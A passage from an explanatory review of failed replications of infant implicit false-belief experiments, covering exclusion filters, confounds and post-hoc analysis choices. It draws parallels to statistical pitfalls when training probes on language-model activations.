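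The researchers had planned to analyse 50 children. At this exclusion rate they would have needed to test about 230, so they stopped early because they thought any result would be hard to interpret with so many exclusions. Dropping the exclusion criterion did not produce the effect either. Of the 58 children who looked at a window during the test, 28 looked at the correct one first.

Seventeen children are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the remade films differed from the originals in their timing. In the originals, the window opened 2.75 seconds after the light and chime began. In the first Salzburg films this gap varied between 1.9 and 3.3 seconds, and in the second experiment it was 3.75 seconds. The team analysed only the first 1.75 seconds, so a child who had learned the films' timing might have looked at the correct window too late to be counted. But adults saw the same films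 as the children in the second experiment, and most of the adults analysed looked at the correct window in time.

Dörrenberg and colleagues used the original films, which avoided the problem of remade ones. They tested 66 children aged 24 months in Hamburg and analysed the anticipatory looks of 57. Several of their choices made a successful replication easier. They added two warm-up trials, in which the actor reached for a toy in plain view. They showed every child both false-belief versions, though they could still analyse the first trial separately, as in the original study. Where they had a clear prediction, they used one-tailed tests, which need less evidence to reach significance. The original finding still did not replicate.

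### The two-lab replication in Copenhagen and Budapest

The most thorough test came from Kampis and colleagues, including Victoria Southgate and Gergely Csibra, two of the original study's three authors. By their count, only one earlier attempt was strictly speaking a direct replication, and its main analysis had left out the filter. Their only change to the original films was to replace the ringing telephone with a bell, because infants in 2019 might not recognise the sound of a telephone from 2007. They preregistered the study, and before seeing the results, the journal agreed in principle to publish it whether or not the replication succeeded.

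The researchers tested 160 infants aged 24 to 26 months, half in each city. They expected heavy losses based on a pilot study and wanted usable data from at least 40 infants even if they lost three-quarters of the sample.

| | Copenhagen | Budapest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested** | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Procedural error | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Inattentive during familiarization | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Looked away during the test | 26 | 20 | 46 |
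| Not looking when the cue came in familiarization | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Looked at neither side in the test | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Left before the filter** | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Looked at the wrong side in familiarization | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| **Analysed** | 25 | 24 | 49 |

The more basic failure was at the filter. The second familiarization trial involves no false belief, yet only 49 of the 90 infants (54%) looked at the correct side, compared with 65% in the original study. Guessing would have produced 45 correct looks. In Copenhagen, 25 of 40 infants (63%) looked correctly, which on its own would have seemed to match the original study, but in Budapest only 24 of 50 (48%) did.

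If infants look more or less at random, about half of them will pass the filter, and those who pass are no more likely to be predicting the actor's behaviour than those who fail. Kampis and colleagues suggest that this may also have happened in the 2007 study, and that some of the infants who seemed to predict the reach may only have been exploring the screen or reacting to the lights.

In the false-belief test, 22 of the 49 infants looked first at the correct side (p = 0.568). The infants also did not look longer at the correct window, which received 47% of the time they spent looking at the two windows (95% confidence interval 36% to 57%).

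The sample was large enough to provide evidence against an effect as large as the original study's. With 22 of 49 first looks correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 31% to 60%, far below the original 85%. A weak tendency to look at the correct side, say 55%, is still possible, but detecting it would require several hundred infants.

The team also checked whether their own choices might have hidden the effect. Their rules on attention were stricter than in 2007 and excluded 34% of the sample, compared with 6% in the original. They repeated the analysis without those rules, and again with the 1.75-second measurement period stated in the original paper. They also tried excluding infants who had not looked at the actor's face before looking at a window or box. None of these changes made a substantial difference.

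Toddlers may have changed, though Kampis and colleagues could not test this explanation. A film that held a two-year-old's attention in 2006 may bore one born more than a decade later. This might explain why so many infants looked away, but it is less clear why those who kept watching failed to anticipate a simple reach. The researchers conclude that the original effect "is not reliable" and that nobody should use it as evidence that children of this age attribute false beliefs.

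### Looking time

Onishi and Baillargeon's looking-time result has held up only slightly better, although the tests of it have been less exact. In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, Powell, Hobbs and colleagues wanted to know whether infants who do well on one implicit task also do well on others, so they first needed tasks that worked. They based their first looking-time task on the false-belief version of the watermelon experiment in which the toy moves from the green box to the yellow one while the woman cannot see.

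As in the original, infants who attribute a false belief to the woman should look longer when she reaches into the box where the toy really is. But if they have noticed only that she does not know where the toy is, they should have no expectation about where she will reach, so they should look equally long at both reaches.

The 18-month-olds looked about equally long at both. Powell and colleagues obtained this result with two versions of the task and two large samples. The first sample was more than 2.5 times the size of those in the studies it built on. They also looked for evidence that the average concealed two groups, infants who understand false beliefs and infants who do not, and found none.

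Equal looking fits the idea that infants register another person's ignorance without working out what that person believes, but an insensitive test would also produce it. The team ran no true-belief condition, because they were interested in differences between children, so the task does not show whether the infants would have looked longer at a reach that ought to surprise them. Their procedure also differed from the original in several ways, partly because they wanted each infant to see both reaches, while Onishi and Baillargeon showed each infant only one.

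Dörrenberg and colleagues report that two other conceptual replications of the watermelon experiment, both from Diane Poulin-Dubois's laboratory, also failed. They got a more encouraging result themselves with a new task, in which a character searched either where he believed an object to be or where it really was. They analysed data from 26 two-year-olds in a false-belief condition and 26 in a true-belief condition. They measured looking time and the size of the pupil, which widens with arousal and attention when the lighting stays constant.

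On both measures, children responded somewhat differently when the character's search did not fit the character's belief, but the effect depended on which of the two outcomes they saw first. If children expect people to act on their beliefs, a mismatched search should surprise them whether it comes first or second. Dörrenberg and colleagues describe the result as limited evidence, under certain conditions.

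None of these studies copied Onishi and Baillargeon's procedure as exactly as Kampis and colleagues copied the two-window task, so the case against the looking-time result is weaker. But no large independent study has repeated all four versions of the original experiment and obtained the same pattern.

### Knowledge and ignorance in ManyBabies 2

Some infant results did replicate, at least in part. Powell and colleagues fully reproduced the result of an interactive task in which two-year-olds respond to another person's ignorance. In a helping task, 18-month-olds behaved much as in the original study, though the team ran only one of its two conditions. It is simpler to recognise that someone does not know where a toy is than to work out where they wrongly think it is, so researchers could sensibly rebuild the field by establishing that ability first.

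ManyBabies 2, an international consortium, took this approach. It includes researchers who reported the original effects, such as Baillargeon, Southgate and Surian, and researchers who had failed to replicate them, such as Kulke and Rakoczy. The main report is *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, toddlers "did not differentiate between knowledge and ignorance as predicted". The full manuscript, included in Zimmer's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025), shows that the toddlers' difference between the two conditions was opposite to the prediction.

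The consortium made new animated films, designed to be more exciting than footage of a woman reaching through a window. A bear chases a mouse. The mouse runs into a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out at one of its two lower exits and hides in the box there. The bear follows it into the tunnel, and both animals are out of sight for four seconds. A viewer who expects the bear to go after the mouse should look at the exit beside the mouse's box. Each person saw four familiarization trials like this.

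In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. There were two conditions:

- In the knowledge condition, the bear saw where the mouse came out and watched it change boxes. The bear also left for a moment in between, while nothing was happening, so that it went away in both conditions.
- In the ignorance condition, the bear saw the mouse enter the tunnel but then went away, and came back only when the mouse was in the second box.

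The bear then entered the tunnel, and the picture froze. The mouse made the same movements at the same times in both conditions, so any difference in looking should come from what the bear had seen. The researchers predicted more looking at the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was. They allowed for some looking at that exit in the ignorance condition, because viewers themselves know the mouse is there.

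Neither condition involved a false belief. The bear in the ignorance condition never saw the mouse enter either box, so it had no mistaken idea of where the mouse was. The consortium left false beliefs for a later study, reasoning that a method that cannot detect the simpler distinction is unlikely to detect the harder one.

The researchers analysed data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, from 47 laboratories. They excluded 36% of the toddlers they tested, compared with 69% in the two-lab replication by Kampis and colleagues. Part of that improvement comes from abandoning the filter, without which the two-lab replication would have excluded 44%. But the films did produce anticipation. On the last familiarization trial, toddlers spent about 62% of their time on the two exits looking at the correct one, and adults about 76%, as estimated with the statistical model.

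The figures below give the share of looking time spent on the exit near the mouse in the first test trial. They come from adding and subtracting the model's estimated effects.

| | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear does not know | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% | 20 points lower when ignorant |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% | 10 points higher when ignorant |

The adults' result was clear, with a 95% interval for the difference of 15 to 26 points. The Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, was over 1,000. Adults even expected an ignorant bear to go to the wrong exit, though it had no reason to prefer either one.

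For toddlers, the interval ran from 3 to 17 points and the Bayes factor was 21, which is strong evidence of a difference in the wrong direction. First looks differed in the same direction, but the evidence was weaker, with a Bayes factor of only 2.4. By the statistical model's estimates, about 57% of toddlers' first looks went to the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 69% when the bear did not.

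Toddlers' looking differed between the two conditions, which would not be expected if the measure were merely noisy. Something about the films affected where they looked, but it was probably not what the bear knew. Neither the toddlers' age nor their success in familiarization explained the result. The researchers offer several explanations, all of which they describe as speculation after the fact. Toddlers may have lost interest in the knowledge condition because it resembled the four trials before it. They may also have failed to notice what the bear could see. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults shifted their gaze between the two animals about 2.5 times on average, and toddlers only about 1.3 times. The most generous explanation is that toddlers understood that the bear was lost and expected the mouse to give it a signal.

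The researchers also warn against concluding that toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance. They designed the films to match a future false-belief experiment, and simpler films might have been easier to follow. Powell and colleagues' success with two-year-olds is one reason to take this possibility seriously. Still, the largest study of toddlers' anticipatory looking so far has not found the effect that a false-belief version would have to build on.

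### The overall count and the explicit task

In 2018, Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy collected 65 published and unpublished replication studies of implicit tasks, 36 of them on anticipatory looking. According to Zimmer's summary, they counted a study as successful if it found all of the original main effects, partial if it found some, and failed if it found none. Partial and failed replications together outnumbered successful ones for every method. The tally does not account for effect sizes, so it gives only a rough picture.

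Kampis and colleagues also list studies that used the two-window films, or versions of them, and did report belief-based looking in 18-month-olds, school-age children, adults, great apes and monkeys. However, published studies may give too favourable a picture, because researchers often leave replications unpublished. Powell and colleagues say they had not originally planned to publish their own replications separately, whether the replications succeeded or failed.

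The explicit task has replicated much more reliably. The 178 studies that Wellman and colleagues pooled show the same course of development, even when researchers changed the characters or the wording of the question. By contrast, researchers using the two-window task have had to ask whether one extra second of chime could explain a failed replication. Dörrenberg and colleagues, who found little with implicit measures, call the explicit findings "highly replicable".

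The contrast is partly because children's answers change a great deal with age, and large effects are easy to replicate. But the infant studies had also reported large effects. Their figure of 17 correct first looks out of 20 is a higher rate than most four-year-olds achieve on the explicit task.

| Task | Original result | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit task (Maxi and the chocolate) | Children begin to answer correctly at about four | Same pattern across 178 studies |
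| Looking time, watermelon in two boxes | 15-month-olds looked longer at reaches that did not fit the woman's belief | Powell and colleagues: not reproduced at 18 months, in two samples. Dörrenberg and colleagues, new task at 24 months: partial, depending on order |
| Anticipatory looking, two windows, toddlers | 17 of 20 correct at 25 months | Schuwerk and colleagues: 7 of 20 and 6 of 17. Dörrenberg and colleagues: not replicated. Kampis and colleagues: 22 of 49 |
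| Anticipatory looking, two windows, adults | Adults looked at the window that fitted the actor's belief | Kulke: not replicated overall. Schuwerk and colleagues: 36 of 54 |
| Anticipatory looking, animated triangle | Infants' first looks followed the triangle's belief | Kulke, adults: replicated for true beliefs only |
| Anticipatory looking, woman who waves | Adults looked longer at the empty box when she believed the ball was there | Kulke, adults: partial at best, in two samples |
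| Anticipatory looking, Low and Watts | Children and adults looked where the character believed the object was | Kulke, adults: replicated, until the team removed two visual cues |
| Interactive task on ignorance | Two-year-olds responded to another person's ignorance | Powell and colleagues: replicated |
| Anticipatory looking, bear and mouse (knowledge against ignorance) | New test, no earlier result | ManyBabies 2: adults as predicted, toddlers in the opposite direction |

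## What a failed replication shows

When psychologists reran the two-window films, 22 of 49 toddlers looked first at the correct window, against 17 of 20 in the original study. Someone who accepts that result could draw any of three conclusions from it:

- **False positive.** The original infants' looks matched the actor's belief by luck, or because of how the researchers selected and analysed the data.
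- **Faulty measure.** The films do not get two-year-olds to predict anything with their eyes, so they cannot reveal what a two-year-old understands.
- **Missing competence.** Two-year-olds do not understand false beliefs.

A failed replication could mean that the original result was a false positive, that the measure is faulty, or that infants lack the competence being tested. All three could be true together, but each needs its own evidence. The infant replications provide much more evidence for the first two explanations than for the third.

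Part of the case for a false positive comes from unpublished studies. Lavelle (2023), in *Growth From Uncertainty*, breaks down Kulke and Rakoczy's survey for the two-window task. Of eight published attempts, five reproduced the original results in full and three in part. Of twelve unpublished attempts, seven reproduced them in part and five failed. If publication were unrelated to outcome, the chance that all five full replications would be among the published attempts would be about 0.4%. Even those five are open to question, because Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018), in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, recognise at most one full replication, which covered only one of the two false-belief films.

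The evidence that the measure was faulty comes from the familiarization trial, where only about half the toddlers looked at the correct side although no false belief was involved. Kampis and colleagues note that infants do look ahead to the goal of an action in other experiments, so the films are probably at fault. They also cite a version of the task by Wang and Leslie (2016) in which the ball stayed in the scene and adults did not look at the correct window either. Any adult can work out where the actor will search, so the measure failed to detect an ability that was certainly present.

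Researchers would need a null result from a measure that works to show that the competence is missing. Kampis and colleagues call their own null results "uninterpretable" on this point. The equal looking times that Powell and colleagues found are similarly hard to interpret, because no true-belief condition showed that the task could detect surprise. ManyBabies 2 comes closest, because its films got toddlers to anticipate the bear's path. But it tested knowledge against ignorance, and Schuwerk and colleagues leave open in their abstract whether the toddlers' results reflect limits of competence or performance.

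### The dispute over changed procedures

In 2018 the journal *Cognitive Development* brought many of the failed replications together in a special issue. Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate, whose own findings were in question, replied in *Interpreting failed replications of early false-belief findings* (2018). They counted over 30 published reports, using 11 methods, of false-belief understanding in children between six months and three years. They argued that differences in procedure could explain many of the failures, and differences in the children's motivation and attention could explain others. But they acknowledged that the second explanation raises doubts about whether some of the tasks can elicit the behaviour they depend on.

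Renée Baillargeon, who wrote the part on looking time, argued that changes to the procedure in some of the failed replications kept infants from forming a clear expectation about what the woman intended. In the original watermelon experiment, the woman reached into the same box on every familiarization trial. In some of the failed replications, she switched boxes between trials, or the experimenters added a blindfold. Baillargeon's objection is reasonable, because the method measures how infants react when an expectation is violated, so they must first form one.

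Poulin-Dubois and her 14 co-authors, many of whom had run the replications, answered that nobody had predicted that only the original familiarization would work. They also argued that changes in procedure were held against failed replications but not against successful ones. Träuble and colleagues (2010) had moved the object back and forth between the boxes during familiarization, yet their positive result is counted as evidence of infant understanding. Baillargeon and her co-authors often cite another study as a strict and successful replication, but before the false-belief task it trained infants to expect that an object would never be where they had last seen it.

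They also found that 11 of 15 publications on false belief that used violation of expectation came from Baillargeon and her former students. These 11 cannot count as independent confirmations, because a quirk in their shared procedure could affect all of them. This does not show that anything is wrong with them, and a laboratory with decades of practice may simply be better at testing infants. Rubio-Fernández (2019), in *Publication standards in infancy research*, reviewed 15 looking-time studies of false belief, found that their experimental parameters varied, and proposed standard rules for reporting them.

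An explanation proposed after a replication fails may still be correct, and researchers can test it. One failed replication of a helping task had placed the boxes very close to the child, and the commentary suggested that the children had grabbed at them on impulse. In a second experiment, with the boxes slightly further away, the success rate rose from 37% to 58%, which was still not reliably above chance. Distance may therefore matter somewhat, but increasing it did not restore the original result. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues also point to a meta-analysis of research on whether newborns imitate adults, which tested many of the factors proposed to explain the conflicting results and found no evidence that any of them made a difference.

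Failed false-belief replications don't show that looking time is unreliable in general. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend violation of expectation as a method used in thousands of studies, with reliable results across designs. It may well work for testing whether infants expect a box to block a swinging screen and still be unreliable for false beliefs, where the infant has to follow a longer series of events and keep track of what someone else saw.

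### The ten-second window

The sharpest exchange was about how long to measure infants' looking. In the new looking-time task by Dörrenberg and colleagues, a character reached into a box for seven seconds, and the picture then froze for 20 seconds. The researchers added up each child's looking over the whole period. Onishi and Baillargeon had instead ended each trial when the infant looked away for two seconds in a row.

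Baillargeon argued that in a long fixed trial any difference in looking time fades as children lose interest, so she reanalysed only the first ten seconds of the still picture. In the false-belief condition, 19 of the 26 children now looked longer at the search that did not fit the character's belief (p = 0.014).

Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski reproduced this result and gave several reasons to distrust it:

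- Nothing singled out ten seconds over eight or thirteen. Baillargeon's spreadsheet listed the difference for every two-second step, so she could see where it was largest before choosing.
- By her own two-second rule, most trials would not have ended by then. At least 54% of the children had not yet looked away for two seconds.
- In the true-belief condition, which she had left out, the same window showed nothing. Only 14 of 26 children looked longer at the unexpected search, and the average looking times were 13.04 and 13.00 seconds. Yet Baillargeon had described true belief as the simpler problem.
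- Comparing only each child's first trial, as the original study had done, produced no significant effect in either condition.

The missing true-belief result is the most serious of these problems. A child who tracks an actor's beliefs should be surprised in both conditions when the actor searches somewhere that doesn't match those beliefs. An effect in only one condition could have a simpler cause, such as interest in a hand entering the box that holds the toy.

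Baillargeon was right that an overlong trial can hide a difference, and her critics accept this in principle. They had chosen 20 seconds because infants in earlier studies typically watched for 15 to 25 seconds before looking away. But a p-value of 0.014 is valid only if the analyst would have used the same window whatever the data looked like. If the analyst chooses the window after seeing the data, the chance of a false positive is higher by an unknown amount.

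Choices like this affect failed replications too. In the second Salzburg experiment on the two-window task, Schuwerk and colleagues found either no difference between the windows or a significant bias towards the wrong one, depending on the gaze measure.

### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a null result should change someone's mind. Suppose someone starts with even odds that two-year-olds understand false beliefs. The numbers that follow are invented.

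Suppose a small study has a 50% chance of a positive result if two-year-olds understand false beliefs (its power) and a 30% chance if they don't. The 30% is far above the conventional 5% to allow for flexible exclusions and analyses. A positive result is then 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, times as likely if two-year-olds understand false beliefs, so it raises the probability that they do from 50% to 62.5%.

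A larger study with a power of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 then finds nothing. A null result has a 10% chance if the understanding exists and a 95% chance if it does not:

odds = 1 × (0.5 / 0.3) × (0.10 / 0.95) ≈ 0.175

Odds of 0.175 to 1 are a probability of about 15%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | After the positive result | After the null result |
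|---|---|---|
| As above | 62.5% | 15% |
| The first study's false-positive rate was really 0.05 | 91% | 51% |
| The person started at 90%, not 50% | 94% | 61% |
| The second study failed its own manipulation check, so its power was only 0.1 | 62.5% | 61% |
| Neither study's measure worked, so a positive result was equally likely either way | 50% | 50% |

A manipulation check tests whether the procedure did what it was supposed to do, such as getting infants to predict a simple reach. If the check fails, a null result is almost as likely when the understanding exists as when it does not, so the probability that it exists falls only from 62.5% to 61%. The manipulation check failed in the two-lab replication.

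The last row best fits the two-window films. If the films never got infants to predict a reach, neither the original success nor the failed replications are evidence about whether infants understand false beliefs, so the films give no one a reason to change what they believed before 2007. In that case, someone who believed only because of the films that infants understand false beliefs has lost that reason but has not gained one to believe the opposite.

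The second and third rows help explain why competent researchers disagree. A person who starts at 90% because of other evidence can accept the null result in full and still think the understanding more likely than not. For Baillargeon and her co-authors, the 30 reports are that other evidence. If each report multiplied the odds by 1.67 and all were independent, they would raise the odds to more than four million to one. That figure is not credible, because it ignores shared methods and unpublished failures. Much of the dispute is therefore about how independent the 30 reports are and how many failures went unpublished, and a single new replication cannot settle either question.

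### Failed replications as calibration

Lavelle, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, sees failed replications as a normal part of building a measure. She draws on Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. The makers of the first thermometers could check them only against people's sense of hot and cold. Once a thermometer agreed with that sense in clear cases, people could use it to correct the sense itself. For example, a thermometer gives a single reading for tepid water that feels warm to a hand that has been in snow and cool to one that has been in a mitten.

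The clear case is that infants expect people and animals to pursue goals, which several other methods support. The ManyBabies 2 team tested its films on this expectation before using them to study knowledge and ignorance. In the pilot work, 68% of 65 toddlers looked to where the bear would go to catch the mouse. On this view, the failures of the two-window task were useful because they showed that many infants fail its familiarization trial for reasons nobody understands.

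Lavelle reports Rubio-Fernández's concern that researchers were adjusting looking-time studies until the results favoured infant understanding. That concern doesn't apply to adjusting films until toddlers anticipate a chase, because both sides already agree that toddlers can do this. But adjusting the films until toddlers appear to follow false beliefs would assume the ability that the study is meant to test.

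Another objection to this kind of account, raised by the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, is that nobody can close in on "a target that isn't there". The makers of thermometers knew that some things are hotter than others, but it is uncertain whether infants anticipate actions based on what others know or believe. Lavelle replies that ruling out a wrong answer is also progress. She would abandon a research programme if its methods kept contradicting its starting assumptions, but not merely because many of its replications had failed.

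Writing before the main results of ManyBabies 2, she expected that if toddlers failed with the calibrated films, researchers could be reasonably confident that the cause was the toddlers' cognitive limits rather than quirks of the films. But the toddlers' looks then differed in the wrong direction, which a simple lack of ability would not produce. A manipulation check has to match the real test in everything except the ability in question. The pilot work did not, because following a chase is easier than following one while also noticing what the bear can see.

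Larger samples do not remove this problem. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, an overview of the ManyBabies projects, points out that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that most tasks cannot distinguish between them.

### Analysts' choices in probe studies

Researchers who train probes on language models make similar choices. They decide which questions to keep and which layer and token to read activations from, much as infant researchers decide which infants to exclude and which time window to use. They also choose the prompt wording, the dataset and the score to report. *Inside-Out* used one wording per question and four kinds of fact, and *LUMOS* read the activations at the last token. These choices are sensible, but other researchers could have chosen differently.

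*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* argues that research on the internal workings of AI models has the kind of statistical weaknesses that troubled psychology and brain imaging. It cites a brain-imaging project in which research groups analysed the same dataset to answer the same question and got different results. It also reports that, in work on language models, small changes in the experiment can alter which parts of a network appear responsible for a behaviour. One of the simplest sources of error is testing many combinations of settings without correcting for the number of tests.

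A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model's activations contain nothing about truth, and a researcher trains a probe for every combination of 32 layers, five token positions and five prompts. The researcher tests all 800 probes on the same 200 statements, half of them true. Each probe's accuracy depends only on chance, so it will typically be within about 3.5 percentage points of 50%. But the best of 800 independent probes would reach about 61%. Someone who saw only that probe would calculate that the probability of scoring that high by chance was about one in a thousand. Real probes at neighbouring layers give similar results, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

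A null result from a probe is as ambiguous as one from infants. The model might lack the knowledge, or might store it at another token or in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. The natural manipulation check is to try the same probe on facts that the model answers correctly however the question is worded. If the probe cannot separate right answers from wrong ones on those facts, its failure on other facts is not evidence that the model doesn't know them.

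### Nested selection and preregistration

The remedy for picking the best of 800 probes is nested selection, which keeps the data for choosing a probe apart from the data for judging it:

1. Set aside a test set and leave it alone.
2. Divide the remaining data in two. Train every probe on one part and compare them on the other.
3. Choose the combination of layer, token and prompt that does best in this comparison.
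4. Score that probe once on the test set.

In the invented example, the top-scoring probe would still score about 61% in the comparison, but its expected score on the test set would be 50%. *LUMOS* followed this principle in choosing its layer.

The same rule applies when researchers rotate the test set, as Villuri and colleagues did with their 30 argument structures. For each structure they test a probe on, they would need to choose the probe's layer using only the other 29. If they picked one layer because it had the best average across all 30 tests, every test would have influenced the choice. A researcher who tries another prompt after seeing a disappointing test score has the same problem, because the test set has influenced the choice of prompt.

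Nested selection cannot help with decisions outside the procedure, such as which datasets to try, when to stop, and whether to publish. Preregistration covers some of these. *Preregistration in infant research* (Havron, 2020) acknowledges that infant researchers find preregistration difficult because they have small samples and few trials per child, they cannot easily predict why they will have to exclude a child, and the size of an effect may change with age. The paper argues that these difficulties make preregistration more valuable, because they leave so many decisions open.

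Researchers who preregister one main analysis can still report others. Kampis and colleagues preregistered their alternative analyses along with the main one and reported them all. The result from Baillargeon's ten-second window would have carried more weight if that window had been preregistered in the same way.

Preregistration offers less protection in probe studies than in infant experiments. An infant experiment has no data to look at until it is run, but anyone with a copy of a model can try a probe in an afternoon and register the plan afterwards. A registration is more convincing if it comes before the test questions exist or the model is released. Alternatively, someone else can keep the test set and score each probe only once.

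### Exact reruns and new models

A researcher with the same model, data and code can repeat a probe study almost exactly and with little effort, whereas nobody can test the same 25-month-olds again. Rerunning a probe study can expose an error or an unrecorded setting, but it also repeats the original study's choices.

Probes are easy to rerun, so a researcher can test all 800 combinations and publish the whole spread of scores, which lets readers see whether the reported score is typical. An infant researcher who wants to know whether a different familiarization would have worked has to recruit more infants.

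It is harder to tell whether a result holds for new data and new models. *Inside-Out* covered many questions but only three models, and their gaps differed so widely that a fourth model's gap could plausibly fall well outside their range.

A replication on a new model can also fail for a reason that doesn't apply to the infant studies. In *LUMOS*, the probe had no advantage on the largest version of the model. A replication on that version would find no hidden knowledge because the model can state what it knows, even if the hidden knowledge in the smaller versions was real.

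## Confounds and what else a signal could track

A result can replicate and still not measure belief. The second premise of the argument for hidden competence is that the signal tracks the content in question. This premise can be undermined by a confound, which is a second factor that varies together with the one under study and could produce the same result. If an actor believes the toy is on the left and has also just turned to the left, an infant's glance to the left could be a response to either. A larger sample does not separate the two, because it only makes the estimate of their combined effect more precise.

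### Two cues in the Low and Watts films

Low and Watts's task, the only one that Kulke's team replicated in full, contained two cues to the correct side that were unrelated to belief. In both familiarization trials, the object went to the side that would later be correct. The actress also turned towards that side at the end of the test film, just before the measurement began.

The team edited the films to counter these cues and showed each version to a different group of adults. A positive score means the adults looked more at the correct side.

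| Films | Adults analysed | Mean score | p-value against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 0.29 | 0.009 |
| Object on each side once during familiarization | 16 | 0.20 | 0.135 |
| The same, plus a turn by the actress towards the wrong side | 18 | −0.08 | 0.652 |

The scores fall as expected if the cues produced the original effect, but the evidence is weak. Only one score is reliably above zero, which does not show that the groups differ from each other. The first two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.578), nor did the last two (p = 0.211) or the first and last (p = 0.084). Reliably detecting the gap between the first and last groups would take about 50 people per group, and detecting the small drop from 0.29 to 0.20 would take more than 400. The last group also came from a separate study, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the other groups.

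Because the samples were small, it is unclear how much each cue contributed. The original films also have a more basic problem that does not depend on sample size. An adult who simply follows the actress's turn will look at the correct side, so the films cannot show that anyone was following her belief.

### Where the ball was last

In the two-window task, a viewer who looks wherever the ball was last will be right in False Belief 1 and wrong in False Belief 2.

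The adults in Kulke's study fit this pattern. They scored 0.53 in False Belief 1 and −0.26 in False Belief 2. Both scores differ reliably from zero, so the overall average of 0.16 combines two opposite effects. If the team had shown only False Belief 1, it would have reported a strong replication, with a higher score than in the Low and Watts task.

However, looking at the ball's last position does not explain all the results. The split appears in how long the adults looked at each window but not in where they looked first. The explanation also does not fit Schuwerk and colleagues' adults or the original toddlers, most of whom looked first at the correct window in False Belief 2.

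### Novelty and distraction

Other confounds are harder to remove because they come from the way experimenters create a false belief. Something has to change while the actor is away or not looking, and the actor's departure and return are striking in themselves. In *False belief in infancy* (2014), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes reviewed more than 20 looking experiments with infants and argued that such events could explain the results of all of them.

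Heyes's low-level novelty account holds that infants look longer at colours, shapes and movements that differ from the ones they remember from earlier in the experiment. They do not need to understand beliefs, or even that the moving arm belongs to a person. The account also relies on retroactive interference, in which a distracting event disrupts memory of whatever came just before it. This happens in many animals and in human adults, and it is one reason that infants who see an object hidden in a new place and are then distracted often search the old place.

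In the watermelon experiment, every infant first saw the woman reach towards the green box three times, so a reach towards the yellow box was new. That explains why infants looked longer at the reach towards yellow when the toy had stayed in the green box. In the two versions where the woman should think the toy is in the yellow box, the infants had just seen the toy itself move towards yellow. By Heyes's reasoning, this made a second movement towards yellow less novel, so they looked longer at the reach towards green.

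In the remaining version, the toy moved to the yellow box while the woman could not see it. The infants saw the movement, but the woman reappeared immediately afterwards. Heyes proposes that her return disrupted their memory of the movement, so the yellow reach still seemed new. The novelty account therefore fits all four results, as the belief account does.

The account relies on some generous assumptions. It requires that after seeing a toy move towards the yellow box once, infants find a reach in that direction less novel than a reach towards the green box, even though they had seen that reach three times. It also doesn't specify how much a distraction erases, which makes it easier to fit to results that are already known.

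Baillargeon blamed some failed replications on familiarization trials in which the woman reached into different boxes. Heyes's account also predicts that such trials would remove the effect, because they make reaches to both boxes familiar, so these failures don't favor either explanation over the other.

For the two-window task, Heyes relies more on distraction. If the ringing telephone and the actor's turn distract the infants, they may miss or forget what the puppet does next, and so believe that the ball is still where they last noticed it. The actor thinks the ball is there too (in the right-hand box in False Belief 1 and the left-hand box in False Belief 2), so the infants would be acting on their own false belief. An eye tracker could test part of this explanation by showing whether the infants watched the ball while the actor's head was turned.

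A study in which infants watched an animated caterpillar had a plainer confound. The experimenters used tall screens to block the caterpillar's view of some cheese, but the screens also hid part of the cheese from the infants. Any effect of the screens could therefore come from what the infants themselves could see.

Heyes regards the two explanations as equally well supported and proposes experiments to separate them. One is an inanimate control, in which an object that infants wouldn't think has a mind makes the same movements as the agent at the same times. If infants look at the same places for the same length of time, they could be producing the original result without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

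The other design uses visors whose effect on sight infants can learn only by wearing them. Infants would try on a red visor they can see through and a blue one they cannot, without ever watching anyone else wear either. An actor would then put one on. Because the visors look alike from outside apart from their colour, infants would have to work out what the actor can see from their own experience of wearing them.

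In 2011, Senju and colleagues let 18-month-olds try either an opaque blindfold or a trick one that looked the same but was see-through. The infants then watched an actor put on a similar blindfold while a puppet removed a toy. Infants who had tried the opaque blindfold looked first at the box where the actor had last seen the toy, while those who had tried the trick one showed no preference.

Novelty in the films doesn't easily explain this result, because both groups saw the same events. Heyes suggests that the blindfold may have been more distracting to infants who had worn an opaque one, so they didn't see the toy being removed. That is possible but requires another assumption. A more serious problem is that the study used a version of the two-window method, which has since failed to get toddlers to anticipate even a simple reach.

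### The timing of an attention check

An experiment with adults shows how an effect that replicates reliably can come from a minor detail of the procedure. In 2010, Kovács, Téglás and Endress showed people films in which a ball rolled behind a screen or out of the scene. A cartoon character watched for part of the time, left and came back. The screen then fell, and people pressed a key as soon as they saw the ball, so the character's belief was irrelevant to their task.

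People who expected no ball reacted faster when the character wrongly expected one than when the character also expected none. Kovács and colleagues concluded that adults track other people's beliefs automatically. They reported a related effect in the looking times of seven-month-olds.

Phillips, Ong and colleagues (2015), in *A Second Look at Automatic Theory of Mind*, ran 13 experiments on the adult version. The first three were direct replications, with two independently made sets of films, and all three reproduced the effect. In these replications, people were also slower when they and the character both expected the ball than when only they did, a pattern the original study had not reported. If a character's expectation speeds up detection, it should not slow people down when it is correct.

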